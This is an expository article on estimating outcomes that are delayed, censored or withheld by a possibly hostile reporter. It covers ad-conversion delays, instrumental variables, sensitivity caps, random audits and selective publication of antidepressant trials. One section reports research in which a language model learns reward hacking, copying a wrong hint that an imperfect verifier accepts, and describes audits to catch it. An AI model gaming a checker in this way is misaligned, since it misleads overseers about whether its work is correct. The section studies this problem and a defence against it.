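*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 15.6 million clicks from Criteo, with purchase within 30 days as the target. The table shows how much of the damage from late labels each method repaired. On this scale, 0% is a model trained with every purchase after the observation window counted as a failure, and 100% is a model trained with all the outcomes known in advance. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model places a random buyer above a random non-buyer. FSIW is an importance-weighting method from 2020.

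| Method | Loss in ranking accuracy repaired | Loss in accuracy of the probabilities repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Chapelle's delay model | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| FSIW | 33.9% | 43.2% |
| ES-DFM | 43.8% | 53.8% |
| TWICE | 81.8% | 89.7% |

TWICE starts from the fact that labels from a short window cannot distinguish few purchases from slow ones. If 10% of clicks lead to a purchase on the first day, the final rate could be 20% with half of the purchases made that day, or 12.5% with four-fifths of them. The system therefore has to learn the delays from purchases as they arrive, but these can be misleading when traffic changes. Suppose half of all buyers buy on the day they click and the other half a week later. If the site has three times as many clicks today as a week ago, three-quarters of today's purchases will be same-day ones, even though buyers are no faster than before. TWICE corrects for this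 by comparing arriving purchases with the number expected from each earlier day's clicks.

In an eight-day live test on the advertising system of the video app Kwai, TWICE raised revenue by 1.9% over the existing system, which already used weights similar to FSIW's. The ratio of predicted to actual purchases moved from 0.961 to 0.990.

Tejera Vicente and colleagues avoid weights by dividing the waiting time into four periods. For each period, a separate output of the network estimates the chance of a purchase among people who have not bought yet. If these chances are 10%, 5%, 3% and 2%, the overall rate is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 18.7%. The first output can be trained on yesterday's clicks, while the last needs older ones. On the Criteo data, this method reduced the error in the average prediction from 3.4 percentage points to 0.26, compared with 0.47 for FSIW. But the ordinary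 network became almost as good overall when Tejera Vicente and colleagues shifted all its predictions by one constant, chosen on a day for which they had the final outcomes. This shows that the delays had mostly distorted the general level of the predictions and had little effect on their order. A live system could not make this correction because it would not yet have those outcomes.

Luo and colleagues also released a benchmark from the shopping app Taobao, with 41 million clicks, 3.7 million purchases and 2 million refunds. Refunds add a second delay, since a late purchase turns an apparent failure into a success and a late refund turns it back into a failure. The next table gives the ranking accuracy for purchases that customers keep. In this table, 0% is the performance of a model that stopped learning after its initial training, so the percentages are not comparable with those in the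 previous table.

| Method | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Daily updates, complete labels only | 42% |
| Continuous updates, late purchases added without weights | 59% |
| Continuous updates, ES-DFM weights for purchases | 67% |
| The same, with weights and a window for refunds too | 70% |
| TESLA, the full method of Luo and colleagues | 81% |

Training on fresh but biased data worked better than training on complete data that was days old, and the weights added less than the freshness did. Most of TESLA's lead over the weighted methods comes from sharing information between the two predictions and from a training rule that emphasises ranking. The weights still matter, because an advertiser who bids for each click needs the right probability as well as the right order. A related benchmark, *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026),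 covers how much money is spent after a click.

*Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) updates a trained network without modelling delays. When a late purchase arrives, the method estimates how the network's weights would have differed if the label had been correct from the start, and shifts them by that amount. The update took 15 seconds, compared with 23 minutes for the original training, and on Criteo it achieved 88% of the gain in ranking accuracy from full retraining. However, the method corrects labels only for purchases that have already arrived, and part of its lead over older methods probably comes from having these newer labels.

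### Stable delays and a waiting window

All the methods that predict late purchases assume that future delays will resemble past ones. Suppose a shop has learned that half of its purchases come on the first day, so it doubles the first-day purchase rate to estimate the final rate. During a sale, four-fifths of purchases come on the first day. If the final rate is still 20%, the shop sees 16% on the first day and predicts 32%. It will discover the mistake only when the late purchases it predicted don't appear, and the sale may be over by then.

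Ding and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they tested models on clicks from 14 days after the training data ended. Chapelle's model and a more recent label-correction method ranked buyers slightly less accurately than a model with no correction, though they still predicted probabilities more accurately. FSIW kept a small advantage on both measures.

Delays also differ between advertisers, because someone who installs a game may take much longer to reach a certain level than a shopper takes to buy shoes. A single delay curve would overestimate one and underestimate the other, so TWICE learns separate curves for groups of similar clicks. Li and colleagues found that using ten fields to describe the clicks worked almost as well as using twenty, and much better than using a single curve.

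The observation window has to be long enough to catch quick purchases and short enough to keep the data fresh. In the Taobao data, ranking accuracy for purchases was highest with a window of about 70 minutes, while accuracy for refunds fell when the window was longer than about 15 minutes. The best length depends on the product and on how fast customers' behaviour changes, so it is unlikely to carry over to another site.

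These systems also need a second, much longer window, after which a click without a purchase counts as a final failure. This window was three days in the Taobao tests and 30 days in the TWICE tests. Without it, the data could not separate customers who will buy next year from those who will never buy. Chapelle's exponential curve still gives an estimate without this limit, but only by assuming that very late purchases follow the same pattern as early ones. A purchase that takes longer than the system's records go back has a revelation probability of zero, and no weight can recover it.

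## What can be recovered when the rule for hiding outcomes is unknown?

A learner that does not know the revelation probabilities cannot work them out from the reports alone. The doctor who gave treatment A to 1,000 patients sees 300 successes and 400 failures, with 300 results missing. Each row of this table would produce that record.

| True success rate | Successes shown | Failures shown |
|---|---|---|
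| 60% | 300 of 600 | 400 of 400 |
| 43% | 300 of 429 | 400 of 571 |
| 30% | 300 of 300 | 400 of 700 |

In the middle row, the reporter shows 70% of results whatever they are, so outcomes are missing at random. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues prove in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any model in which hiding depends on the hidden outcome, there is another that fits the visible data equally well and in which outcomes are missing at random. The two models make different predictions about the hidden outcomes, but no test of fit can distinguish them.

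Koyuncu and colleagues cite a textbook's estimate that 99% of analysts who fill in missing values assume, directly or indirectly, that the values are missing at random. An adversary can therefore usually guess which assumption to violate.

To do better, the learner needs more information and an assumption that connects it to the hidden outcomes. A hostile reporter can violate an assumption about its own behaviour, so assumptions about things someone else controls, such as which judge hears which case, are safer.

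### A side variable that the reporter ignores

Mahrooghi and colleagues use a side variable that the learner always sees to handle bandit problems with outcomes missing not at random. The variable must be related to the outcome, but among cases with the same outcome, it must be unrelated to which ones the reporter shows.

Suppose every patient has a blood test two weeks into treatment A. The result is good for 70% of the patients whose treatment eventually succeeds and 25% of the others, though the doctor doesn't know these figures. The reporter hides half of the successes without looking at the test results.

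| Blood test | Successes seen | Failures seen | Results missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 210 | 100 | 210 |
| Bad | 90 | 300 | 90 |

Let x be the number of hidden successes for each visible success, and z the number of hidden failures for each visible failure. Because the reporter ignores the test, x and z are the same in both rows, so

210x + 100z = 210

90x + 300z = 90.

The only solution is x = 1 and z = 0. There is one hidden success for every visible success, and there are no hidden failures, so the true success rate is 600 in 1,000. The doctor has also recovered the probability that an outcome is revealed, which is 1/(1 + x) = 0.5 for successes and 1/(1 + z) = 1 for failures.

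The method works only if the equations contain enough information to determine x and z, a condition called *completeness*. If the outcome has a finite number of possible values, the side variable needs at least as many, and the equations must not duplicate one another. If good tests were equally common among successes and failures, both rows would give the same equation up to a constant factor, and many values of x and z would fit.

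A side variable that is only weakly related to the outcome is nearly as bad. Suppose the test result is good for 52% of successes and 48% of failures. The doctor should then expect 156 good results among the 300 patients with missing outcomes. If there happen to be 150 instead, the estimated success rate falls from 60% to 45%. With the stronger test in the table, the same six-patient difference would lower the estimate only to 59%.

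Mahrooghi and colleagues build these estimates into an upper-confidence-bound rule. They prove that its regret grows roughly like √T, multiplied by a factor that rises when the equations are nearly duplicates or outcomes are rarely visible. The rule performed well in simulations with ten options, five possible outcomes and five values of the side variable, but they built the simulated reporter to satisfy the assumption. The regret bound does not cover continuous outcomes.

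The doctor cannot check the assumption against the data. If the reporter had chosen what to report based on the test alone, the outcomes would be missing at random, and averaging within each test group would be correct. That calculation gives 46% for the table above, which fits the 1,000 records as well as 60% does.

A reporter who can see the blood tests can defeat the method. Treatment A has 420 successes with a good test and 180 with a bad one. The reporter hides 156 of the first kind and 144 of the second, which is 30% of all the patients in each test group. The doctor's equations become

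264x + 100z = 156

36x + 300z = 144,

and the solution is x = z = 3/7. The doctor concludes that the reporter hid 30% of everything regardless of the result, and estimates a success rate of 43%, the naive average. A test with more possible values would not expose the trick, as long as each group contained enough successes to hide. The method is safe only if the reporter cannot see the side variable or guess it from anything except the outcome. An overseer could arrange this by keeping the blood tests secret until all the reports are in.

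### Lenient and strict decision-makers

When decisions determine which outcomes are visible, differences between decision-makers can help recover some of the hidden ones. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, so we can observe whether they reoffend. If a court assigns cases at random, both judges see similar defendants, and the lenient judge's records provide evidence about outcomes missing from the strict judge's records.

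*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses this idea to compare algorithms with human decision-makers, in a method called *contraction*. Suppose a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them reoffend. A lenient judge releases 900 of another 1,000. The researcher ranks those 900 by the algorithm's risk score and removes the 200 highest-scoring, which leaves 700 people whose outcomes are all known. If 110 of those 700 reoffended, the algorithm would have released as many people as the strict judge, with 30 fewer reoffenders.

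Contraction cannot evaluate an algorithm that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. It also assumes that the algorithm would detain nearly everyone that judge detained, because those people's outcomes are unknown. Anyone who controls which judge gets which defendants can rig the comparison. For example, a developer could make the algorithm look better than it is by sending safer defendants to the lenient judge.

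In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) call contraction a heuristic and ask what can be learned from the records. They treat the assignment of cases to decision-makers as an *instrumental variable*, which affects whether an outcome is visible but is otherwise unrelated to it. The decision-makers must differ in how they decide, and among cases with the same recorded features, the assignment must be unrelated to the outcome and to any unrecorded facts.

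Suppose a bank assigns similar applicants at random to three loan officers. For each officer, the worst-case range for the repayment rate among all applicants runs from the share who were approved and repaid to that share plus the share the officer rejected.

| Officer | Approved | Approved and repaid | Possible repayment rate of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 61% | 61% to 81% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 40% to 90% |
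| 3 | 70% | 65% | 65% to 95% |

The true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 65% and 81%. Officer 3 approves fewer people than officer 1 but finds more good borrowers, which raises the lower limit. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can narrow the combined range without further assumptions.

A stronger assumption gives a single number. With two officers, the formula divides the difference in the share approved and repaid by the difference in the share approved. For officers 1 and 2, this gives (61 − 40)/(80 − 50), or 70%. If officer 1 approves everyone officer 2 would and some others, 70% is the repayment rate of those others. The assumption is that this is also the rate for all applicants.

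This is correct if, for example, the lenient officer raises every applicant's chance of approval by the same number of percentage points. It is usually wrong if the lenient officer mainly approves extra borderline cases. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real problems. Sometimes the error is detectable because the result is impossible. For officers 1 and 3, the formula gives (61 − 65)/(80 − 70), a repayment rate of −40%. But a false assumption can also produce a believable rate, such as 70%.

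To train a classifier without the strong assumption, they minimise its worst-case error. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means predicting yes when the midpoint of the range is above one half. They tested the method on 10,459 loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers who relied partly on information missing from the records, then hid the outcomes of the applicants those officers rejected. Importance weighting based on recorded features did about as well as ignoring the selection. The worst-case method did better, especially when the missing information strongly influenced decisions. It did better than the exact formula even when the formula's assumption held, perhaps because the formula divides one estimate by another, which makes it unstable.

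The worst-case range contains the true repayment rate even when an officer is dishonest, provided someone else assigns the applicants at random and counts them all. Suppose the true rate is 65%, and an honest officer approves half of the applicants, with 40% of all applicants approved and repaid. A second officer, who wants rejected applicants to look like bad risks, approves the same kinds of people plus another 25% of applicants, chosen because they will default. The exact formula gives a repayment rate of (40 − 40)/25, or 0%, for the extra applicants. The second officer's range runs from 40% to 65%, which still includes the true rate. Dishonest officers can, however, make the range too wide to be useful.

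Chang and Wiens use the difference in how often doctors test two groups of patients to estimate disease in untested patients. They first train a model on tested patients, then use it to give each untested patient a probability of disease. They retrain the model on these estimates, lowering them most for patients of a kind that doctors usually test, and repeat the process. The method assumes that, among patients whose other recorded features are the same, the group affects testing but not disease. Its assumptions would be violated if doctors chose whom to test based on unrecorded symptoms, and it provides no information about patients who had no chance of a test.

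### When every expert makes the same decision

If all the decision-makers reject a certain kind of case, comparing their decisions can't show how those cases would have turned out. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, use agreement among experts in place of the missing outcomes. They train a model to predict expert decisions, then check whether each confident prediction rests on the past decisions of many experts or only a few. They use the experts' decision as the training label where many experts appear to agree, and the observed outcomes elsewhere.

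On calls to a child-welfare hotline, this improved the model's precision for high-risk cases that the usual label, whether the child was removed from home, did not fully capture. But experts can agree because they share a prejudice, and there is no way to tell from the records whether they do or whether they share knowledge. A reporter who controls several experts' decisions could also fake agreement.

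*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies a similar problem in patients who are in a coma after cardiac arrest. For some of these patients, nobody can observe their chances of recovery. The paper evaluates models separately on this group, using experts' guesses about what would have happened. The guesses are imperfect, but evaluating the two groups separately prevents good results on patients with known outcomes from hiding poor results on the others.

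### Demand above the stock

When a shop sells out, that day's demand is a censored outcome. If the shop learns only from the days when some stock was left, it learns from the days of low demand.

Suppose daily demand for bread is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 loaves, so the average is 50. A shop that stocks 50 loaves sells out on half of all days, and average demand on the other days is 25. If the shop then stocks 25, the average on days with bread left falls to 12.5, and the stock keeps shrinking towards zero. Old, complete records slow the decline but do not prevent it. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* analyses a learner that aims for

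(1 − ρ) × true average + ρ × average on days without a sell-out,

where ρ is the weight on new data. At ρ = 0.5, the shop's stock falls from 50 to 37.5, then to 34.4, and settles at 33.3, a third below the true average.

The study's own system, PIC-RL, estimates demand when supply runs out instead of ignoring those periods. It assumes that demand follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the stock is a, expected demand after a sell-out is

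μ + σ × λ((a − μ)/σ),

where λ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z divided by the area under the curve above z. For a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 20 and a stock of 50, the estimate is 66 loaves. PIC-RL penalises itself in proportion to the estimated shortfall, and the penalty grows with each consecutive shortage until it reaches a cap. This pushes the stock up again if it has become stuck too low.

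In tests on three records of demand for Alibaba's computing services, with simulated shortages, removing the estimated penalties raised the average error by 55% to 115%. Keeping the penalties but removing their growth raised it by 40% to 113%. These results depend on both the censored data and earlier records without shortages, from which PIC-RL first learned the mean and spread of demand.

A shop cannot tell from its sales records whether the normal curve correctly describes demand above the stock level. If demand on sold-out days averaged 150 loaves instead of 66, a shop that never stocked more than 50 would have the same records. The shop can find out only by occasionally stocking more than it expects to sell, which wastes some bread.

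The problem is worse if today's demand influences tomorrow's, since a sell-out then hides information that the shop needs for its next forecast. Gundem and Qi (2025), in *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy*, show that the policy a fully informed shop would follow may be impossible to identify from censored records. They instead look for the best policy based on what the shop can see, including the length of the current run of sell-outs. But if that policy would lead to five sell-outs in a row and the longest run on record is three, the records contain no evidence about what happens after five. A cautious version of their algorithm lowers its profit estimates where data are scarce.

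These models also assume that the stock level is unrelated to anything about demand that the learner doesn't know. Suppose a warehouse manager who wants smaller orders puts out only 30 loaves on days when demand will be about 80. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, the formula estimates demand on those days at 56. A learner who sets the stock level can't be misled this way, but a reporter who sets it can violate the assumption at will.

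### Capping the influence of the outcome

In *sensitivity analysis*, a learner assumes a limit on how strongly hiding depends on the outcome, rather than assuming the two are unrelated, and calculates what follows. For example, researchers have asked how strongly a hidden trait would have to be linked to both smoking and lung cancer to explain why smokers get the disease more often. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes one common version, in which a number Γ limits the ratio between the odds of receiving a treatment for two people with identical recorded features.

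The same cap can apply to reporting. The odds of a report are the chance that the reporter shows a result divided by the chance that the reporter hides it. If these odds differ between successes and failures by at most a factor of Γ, then the odds of success differ between hidden and visible results by at most the same factor. Treatment A has 300 visible successes and 400 visible failures, so its visible odds of success are 0.75. At Γ = 2, the hidden odds can be as high as 1.5, which would mean 180 successes among the 300 missing results and a true success rate of 48%.

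| Largest ratio allowed, Γ | Treatment A's possible success rate | Is B, at 50%, certainly better? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | Yes |
| 2 | 38% to 48% | Yes |
| 3 | 36% to 51% | No |
| 10 | 32% to 56% | No |
| No limit | 30% to 60% | No |

*Causal inference with ordinal outcomes* (2026) summarises such an analysis by the largest Γ at which the conclusion still holds. For the claim that B is better, that value is 2.67. If the reporter might favour failures more strongly than that, the analysis does not support the claim.

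*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) instead caps the share of the population in which a hidden factor may operate. For a yes-or-no outcome, raising the cap from zero to one widens the result from a single value to the assumption-free bounds.

The learner cannot estimate Γ from the data, and a hostile reporter has no reason to stay within whatever cap the learner chooses. The reporter in the example shows every failure and only half of the successes, so no finite Γ is large enough. A cap is reasonable only if something outside the reporter's control enforces it, and even then it may help little. Suppose a faulty connection loses a tenth of all reports at random, and an enforceable rule makes the reporter pass on at least half of the successes and half of the failures. Revelation probabilities then lie between 45% and 90%, which allows a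 Γ of up to 11. Treatment A's success rate could be anything from 32% to 57%, which is hardly narrower than the range without a cap.

### Finding a better rule without a cap

A learner can sometimes tell that one decision rule is better than another without knowing how accurate either is. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) make no assumption about how the hiding of an outcome depends on its value. They ask whether an alternative to an existing algorithm would be more accurate for two groups of people without being less fair. They measure fairness by how equally the two groups receive favourable decisions, which does not depend on the missing outcomes.

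One way to compare an alternative algorithm with the existing one is to assume that the existing one was correct wherever the outcome is missing, which is the assumption that most favours it. Suppose the two algorithms disagree about 150 people with known outcomes, and the alternative is right about 110 and wrong about 40. They also disagree about 50 people whose outcomes are missing. Even if the alternative is wrong about all 50, it makes 20 fewer mistakes overall (110 − 40 − 50). Cases on which the two algorithms agree don't affect the difference.

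Liu and colleagues prove that only this one way of filling the gaps needs to be checked. If the existing algorithm can be improved even then, some single alternative is more accurate for both groups whatever the missing outcomes are, and at least as fair. They also show how to find the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement. The result requires yes-or-no outcomes and some visible outcomes of both kinds for every type of case, so it doesn't cover people whom the existing algorithm always rejects. They have not yet applied it to real data, and they still have to assume that outcomes are missing at random to determine the exact trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

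A reporter who knows this method can prevent it from finding a real improvement but cannot make it certify a false one. In the example, the reporter could hide ten more of the cases that the alternative got right. Each would then count as a mistake instead of a success, which would eliminate the guaranteed advantage of 20. The learner would therefore keep the existing algorithm.

A learner that can pay to uncover some of the hidden outcomes can reduce its uncertainty. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which studies the risk of very large losses, calculates how much uncertainty revealing each kind of outcome would remove. The learner makes the best use of a limited budget by uncovering the outcomes that remove the most uncertainty per unit of cost.

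## How much do audits of withheld outcomes buy?

In an *audit*, someone other than the reporter picks a random sample of the withheld outcomes and finds out what they were. Unlike most of the corrections so far, this doesn't depend on knowing or assuming anything about how the reporter hides outcomes. In the first section's example, where a reporter hides 300 of treatment A's successes among 1,000 patients, auditing eight of the withheld outcomes can be enough to show that A is better than B.

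### Following up a random sample of the missing cases

The method comes from survey research. *Sample survey theory and methods* traces it to Hansen and Hurwitz, who proposed in 1946 that researchers contact people by mail and then interview only a sample of those who don't reply. This saves money because interviews cost much more than letters. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, describes a more recent use in a large American opinion survey.

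Suppose an auditor checks each withheld outcome with probability a. The learner counts every revealed outcome once and every audited outcome 1/a times, so its estimate of the average over n cases is

(1/n) × Σ [RY + (1 − R)CY/a],

where R is 1 if the reporter shows the outcome and C is 1 if the auditor checks it. This is importance weighting with a probability of 1 for revealed outcomes and a for withheld ones. The auditor sets a, so nobody has to estimate it, and the estimate is unbiased whatever the hiding rule, even if the reporter reads every result before deciding.

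The price is again extra random error. Each withheld case adds Y²(1/a − 1), so the total variance per case is

Var(Y) + (1/a − 1) × E[(1 − R)Y²].

For treatment A, Var(Y) is 0.24, and E[(1 − R)Y²], the share of patients whose success the reporter hides, is 0.3. The table shows what it takes to estimate A's success rate with a standard error of 0.02.

| Share of withheld results audited | Patients needed | Audits needed |
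|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 600 | 0 |
| All | 600 | 180 |
| Half | 1,350 | about 200 |
| One in ten | 7,350 | about 220 |

The number of audits hardly changes as the audit rate a falls, and it never exceeds 225. A low audit rate mainly increases the number of patients needed. It therefore suits a learner that already has thousands of records and pays only for the audits, but not one for which each new patient is expensive.

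The auditor must choose whom to follow up at random instead of pursuing whoever is easiest to reach. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* warns that without a random subsample, it is debatable whether the businesses that answer a survey still form a probability sample.

### Guessing first and auditing the guess

The learner can reduce the extra error by guessing each withheld outcome and using the audits to correct the guesses, as in the doubly robust estimator. If the guess is g, the added variance becomes (1/a − 1) × E[(1 − R)(Y − g)²].

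The plain method is equivalent to guessing zero every time. That is the worst possible guess for treatment A, because every withheld result is a success. These are the requirements for the same standard error of 0.02 when the auditor checks one withheld result in ten:

| Guess for each withheld result | Patients needed | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,350 | about 220 |
| 0.5 | 2,290 | about 70 |
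| 0.9 | 670 | about 20 |

The learner's guess about a withheld outcome can come from earlier audits, a prediction model or suspicion about the reporter's motives. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the learner makes the guess before seeing the audited result. Assuming that a withheld outcome is bad is risky without audits, but here the audits correct the errors it causes.

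Often the learner only needs to know which option is better. Among the 1,000 patients, 30% are visible successes and another 30% have withheld results, so A beats B's 50% success rate if more than two-thirds of the withheld results are successes. If two-thirds or fewer were successes, there would be less than a 4% chance that eight random audits would all find successes. After 20 audits that all found successes, the learner could say with 95% confidence that A's success rate among these patients is between 56% and 60%, compared with a range of 30% to 60% without audits. The learner would need more audits if the reporter hid a mixture of successes and failures, especially if the two treatments had similar success rates.

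### Auditing the answers a checker accepts

An audit can also help when nothing appears to be missing. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026) studies language models whose rewards come from an automatic checker, or *verifier*, that accepts some wrong answers. Every answer receives a reward, but the learner isn't shown whether an accepted answer is correct.

The training record cannot reveal whether the verifier accepted wrong answers. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier, but every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. If training starts from the same point and makes the same random choices, the model gives the same first answer in both worlds, receives the same reward and changes in the same way. Its second answer is then also the same, and so on until training ends. The two records are identical, including every probability and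 gradient, so an alarm that uses only the record will go off as often in the world without errors as in the world with them.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong is not enough to identify them. The same record can come from two worlds in which the correct and wrong answers are swapped, so a change that makes errors rarer in one would make correct answers rarer in the other. The proof covers only methods that use just the training record. A monitor with information about the task, such as what a faked test looks like, can rule out some of these worlds.

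Training can also make the errors more common. In the simplest case, with one correct answer, one wrongly accepted answer and one rejected answer, training favours whichever accepted answer the model already gives more often. Moya and colleagues simulated training with different starting mixtures. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

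Each audit reveals whether one accepted answer is correct. The method they propose, *projected audit correction*, uses these labels to adjust each training update:

- It estimates which change to the model's weights would make wrongly accepted answers less likely. To do this, it divides each audited error's contribution by the probability of its audit, as in two-stage sampling.
- It removes the part of that change that would affect how fast the overall acceptance rate grows. Since accepted answers are either correct or wrong, whatever probability the correction takes from the errors must go to correct answers.

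The second step matters because correct and wrong answers depend on the same weights, so suppressing wrong answers can also suppress correct ones. In a simulation with a small neural network, the correction without this step at first reduced both kinds of answer. The guarantee for the full method assumes exact gradients, a verifier that never rejects a correct answer, and audits that cover every error. Partial audits can also work if the resulting correction still points away from the errors as a whole.

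To test the method on a language model, they trained Qwen2-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it earned the full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject.

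| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier's reward only | 2.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| With audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, so the reward made performance look nearly perfect. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers instead of all of them lost only two percentage points.

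This was an easy case for partial audits because the planted error was always the same, so any audited example of it was informative about the rest. A real model may learn to produce several kinds of wrong answer that the verifier accepts, some of them rare. If one kind makes up one in 1,000 accepted answers, a random audit of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including an example. Auditing a quarter of all accepted answers would also be impractical for people, though a slower, more thorough automatic test might manage it.

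### What the journals left out

Clinical trials show how much an audit can uncover when a complete record exists. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug, the company must submit the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The agency also receives each trial's plan before the trial begins. Its files therefore include trials that were never published in a journal.

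*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared these files with the published literature for 12 antidepressants.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Number of trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

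Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but only 38 of all 74 trials, published and unpublished, were positive (51%). The published reports made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full data did, and 11% to 69% more effective for individual drugs. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the negative results or journals had rejected them.

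Leaving out trials accounts for only part of the distortion. If the journals had described all 51 published trials as the FDA did, 37 would have appeared positive, or 73%. No choice of 23 trials to hide from the 74 could have raised the figure above 75%, so the selection had nearly the greatest possible effect. The rest of the rise, to 94%, came from negative trials that the journals presented as positive. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* describes how this happened in an overlapping set of trials. Some articles omitted unfavourable measurements, and others replaced a trial's main outcome with a secondary one that looked better.

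An auditor who recovered all 23 missing trials but accepted the published results as reported would have counted 49 positive trials out of 74, or 66%. Audits therefore have to check some of the reported results as well as the withheld ones.

In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs. They exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs, and the exaggeration disappeared when the comparison included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. New laws on trial registration had come into force in the meantime, but there had also been lawsuits and bad publicity, and we can't tell from the data how much each contributed to the improvement.

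Five of the seven trials of one newer drug, vilazodone, were negative and unpublished. With so few missing trials, sampling saves little, and the auditor should check all five. Two-stage sampling works best with many small cases, such as patients.

### Listing cases before their outcomes exist

An auditor can sample only from a list of cases, so an audit misses any patient the clinic never recorded. Someone therefore has to list each case before the reporter knows its outcome.

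Trial registration helps auditors find whole trials whose results were withheld. US rules require certain trials to register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to report summary results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. If the entry also names the main outcome in advance, a reader can check whether the published article uses a different one.

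In a trial, an outside office could number each patient when treatment starts, so that any missing report leaves a gap in the sequence. The office would also have to publish the final total, because otherwise the clinic could withhold reports on the last 50 patients without leaving a gap. A system that trains language models could likewise number each rollout when it begins.

An auditor can use a second source to check whether the list is complete. Suppose the auditor draws 50 patients at random from a pharmacy's records of who received treatment A and finds all of them on the clinic's list. The auditor can be 95% confident that the list omits no more than 6% of the treatment A patients in the pharmacy's records. This check cannot detect patients missing from both the list and those records.

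### Deadlines and enforcement

Without a deadline, a suppressed result looks the same as a late one. The deadline must also run from a date that the reporter cannot change. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some researchers deliberately left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing the results. Setting a latest end date at registration, and allowing only public extensions, would make this harder.

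In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of trials that were past their reporting deadline and very likely subject to US rules had no results on the public registry. On March 30, 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took more than a year on average to appear.

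Enforcement is weak. The FDA can fine a trial's sponsor, but Columbia Gorge News reported after the March reminders that none of the agency's 232 preliminary notices since 2013 or eight formal notices since 2021 had led to a fine. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters, sent to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October.

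Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a study of the first 234 trials with results due on the new European registry. Sponsors had reported results for 116 on time and 20 late, and had published no substantive results for the other 98. The study also found 47 "results" documents that left out the data for a main outcome, the number of participants or both. Apparently no regulator had checked the contents. In a July 2026 letter, EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network*, the regulators promised to publish how many trials have result summaries by the end of the year. That count will be misleading if it includes documents without real results.

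Reminders alone can bring in many missing results. CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back* reports that, under an older European system, the share of trials with the required results rose from 49.5% in early 2018 to 83.6% after regulators began emailing late researchers. The regulators could not issue fines at the time. In Denmark, RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that about 230 of some 300 missing results appeared after the regulator contacted the sponsors.

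Neglect probably explains many of the missing results. Among French trials completed in 2021, registries had results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials but only 21% of public-sector ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). Public hospitals and universities reported less often even though they usually have less money at stake in a favourable result than drug companies do.

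Bias can grow even when more trials are reported. Suppose half of 100 trials are positive, and 50 go unreported at random through neglect. The visible success rate is still about 50%. Reminders then raise the number of reported trials to 84, but sponsors deliberately withhold the other 16, all of which are negative. The visible rate is now 50 out of 84, or about 60%. Someone who looked only at the compliance rate would think reporting had improved, but a random audit of the 16 would show that the missing results were negative.

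Other evidence is more encouraging. After approving a drug, the FDA often requires further studies of it or accepts a company's commitment to do them. RAPS's *Study* reports that companies completed these for nearly nine out of ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results. This may be because the agency knows in advance exactly which studies to expect.

### Choosing cases the reporter cannot predict

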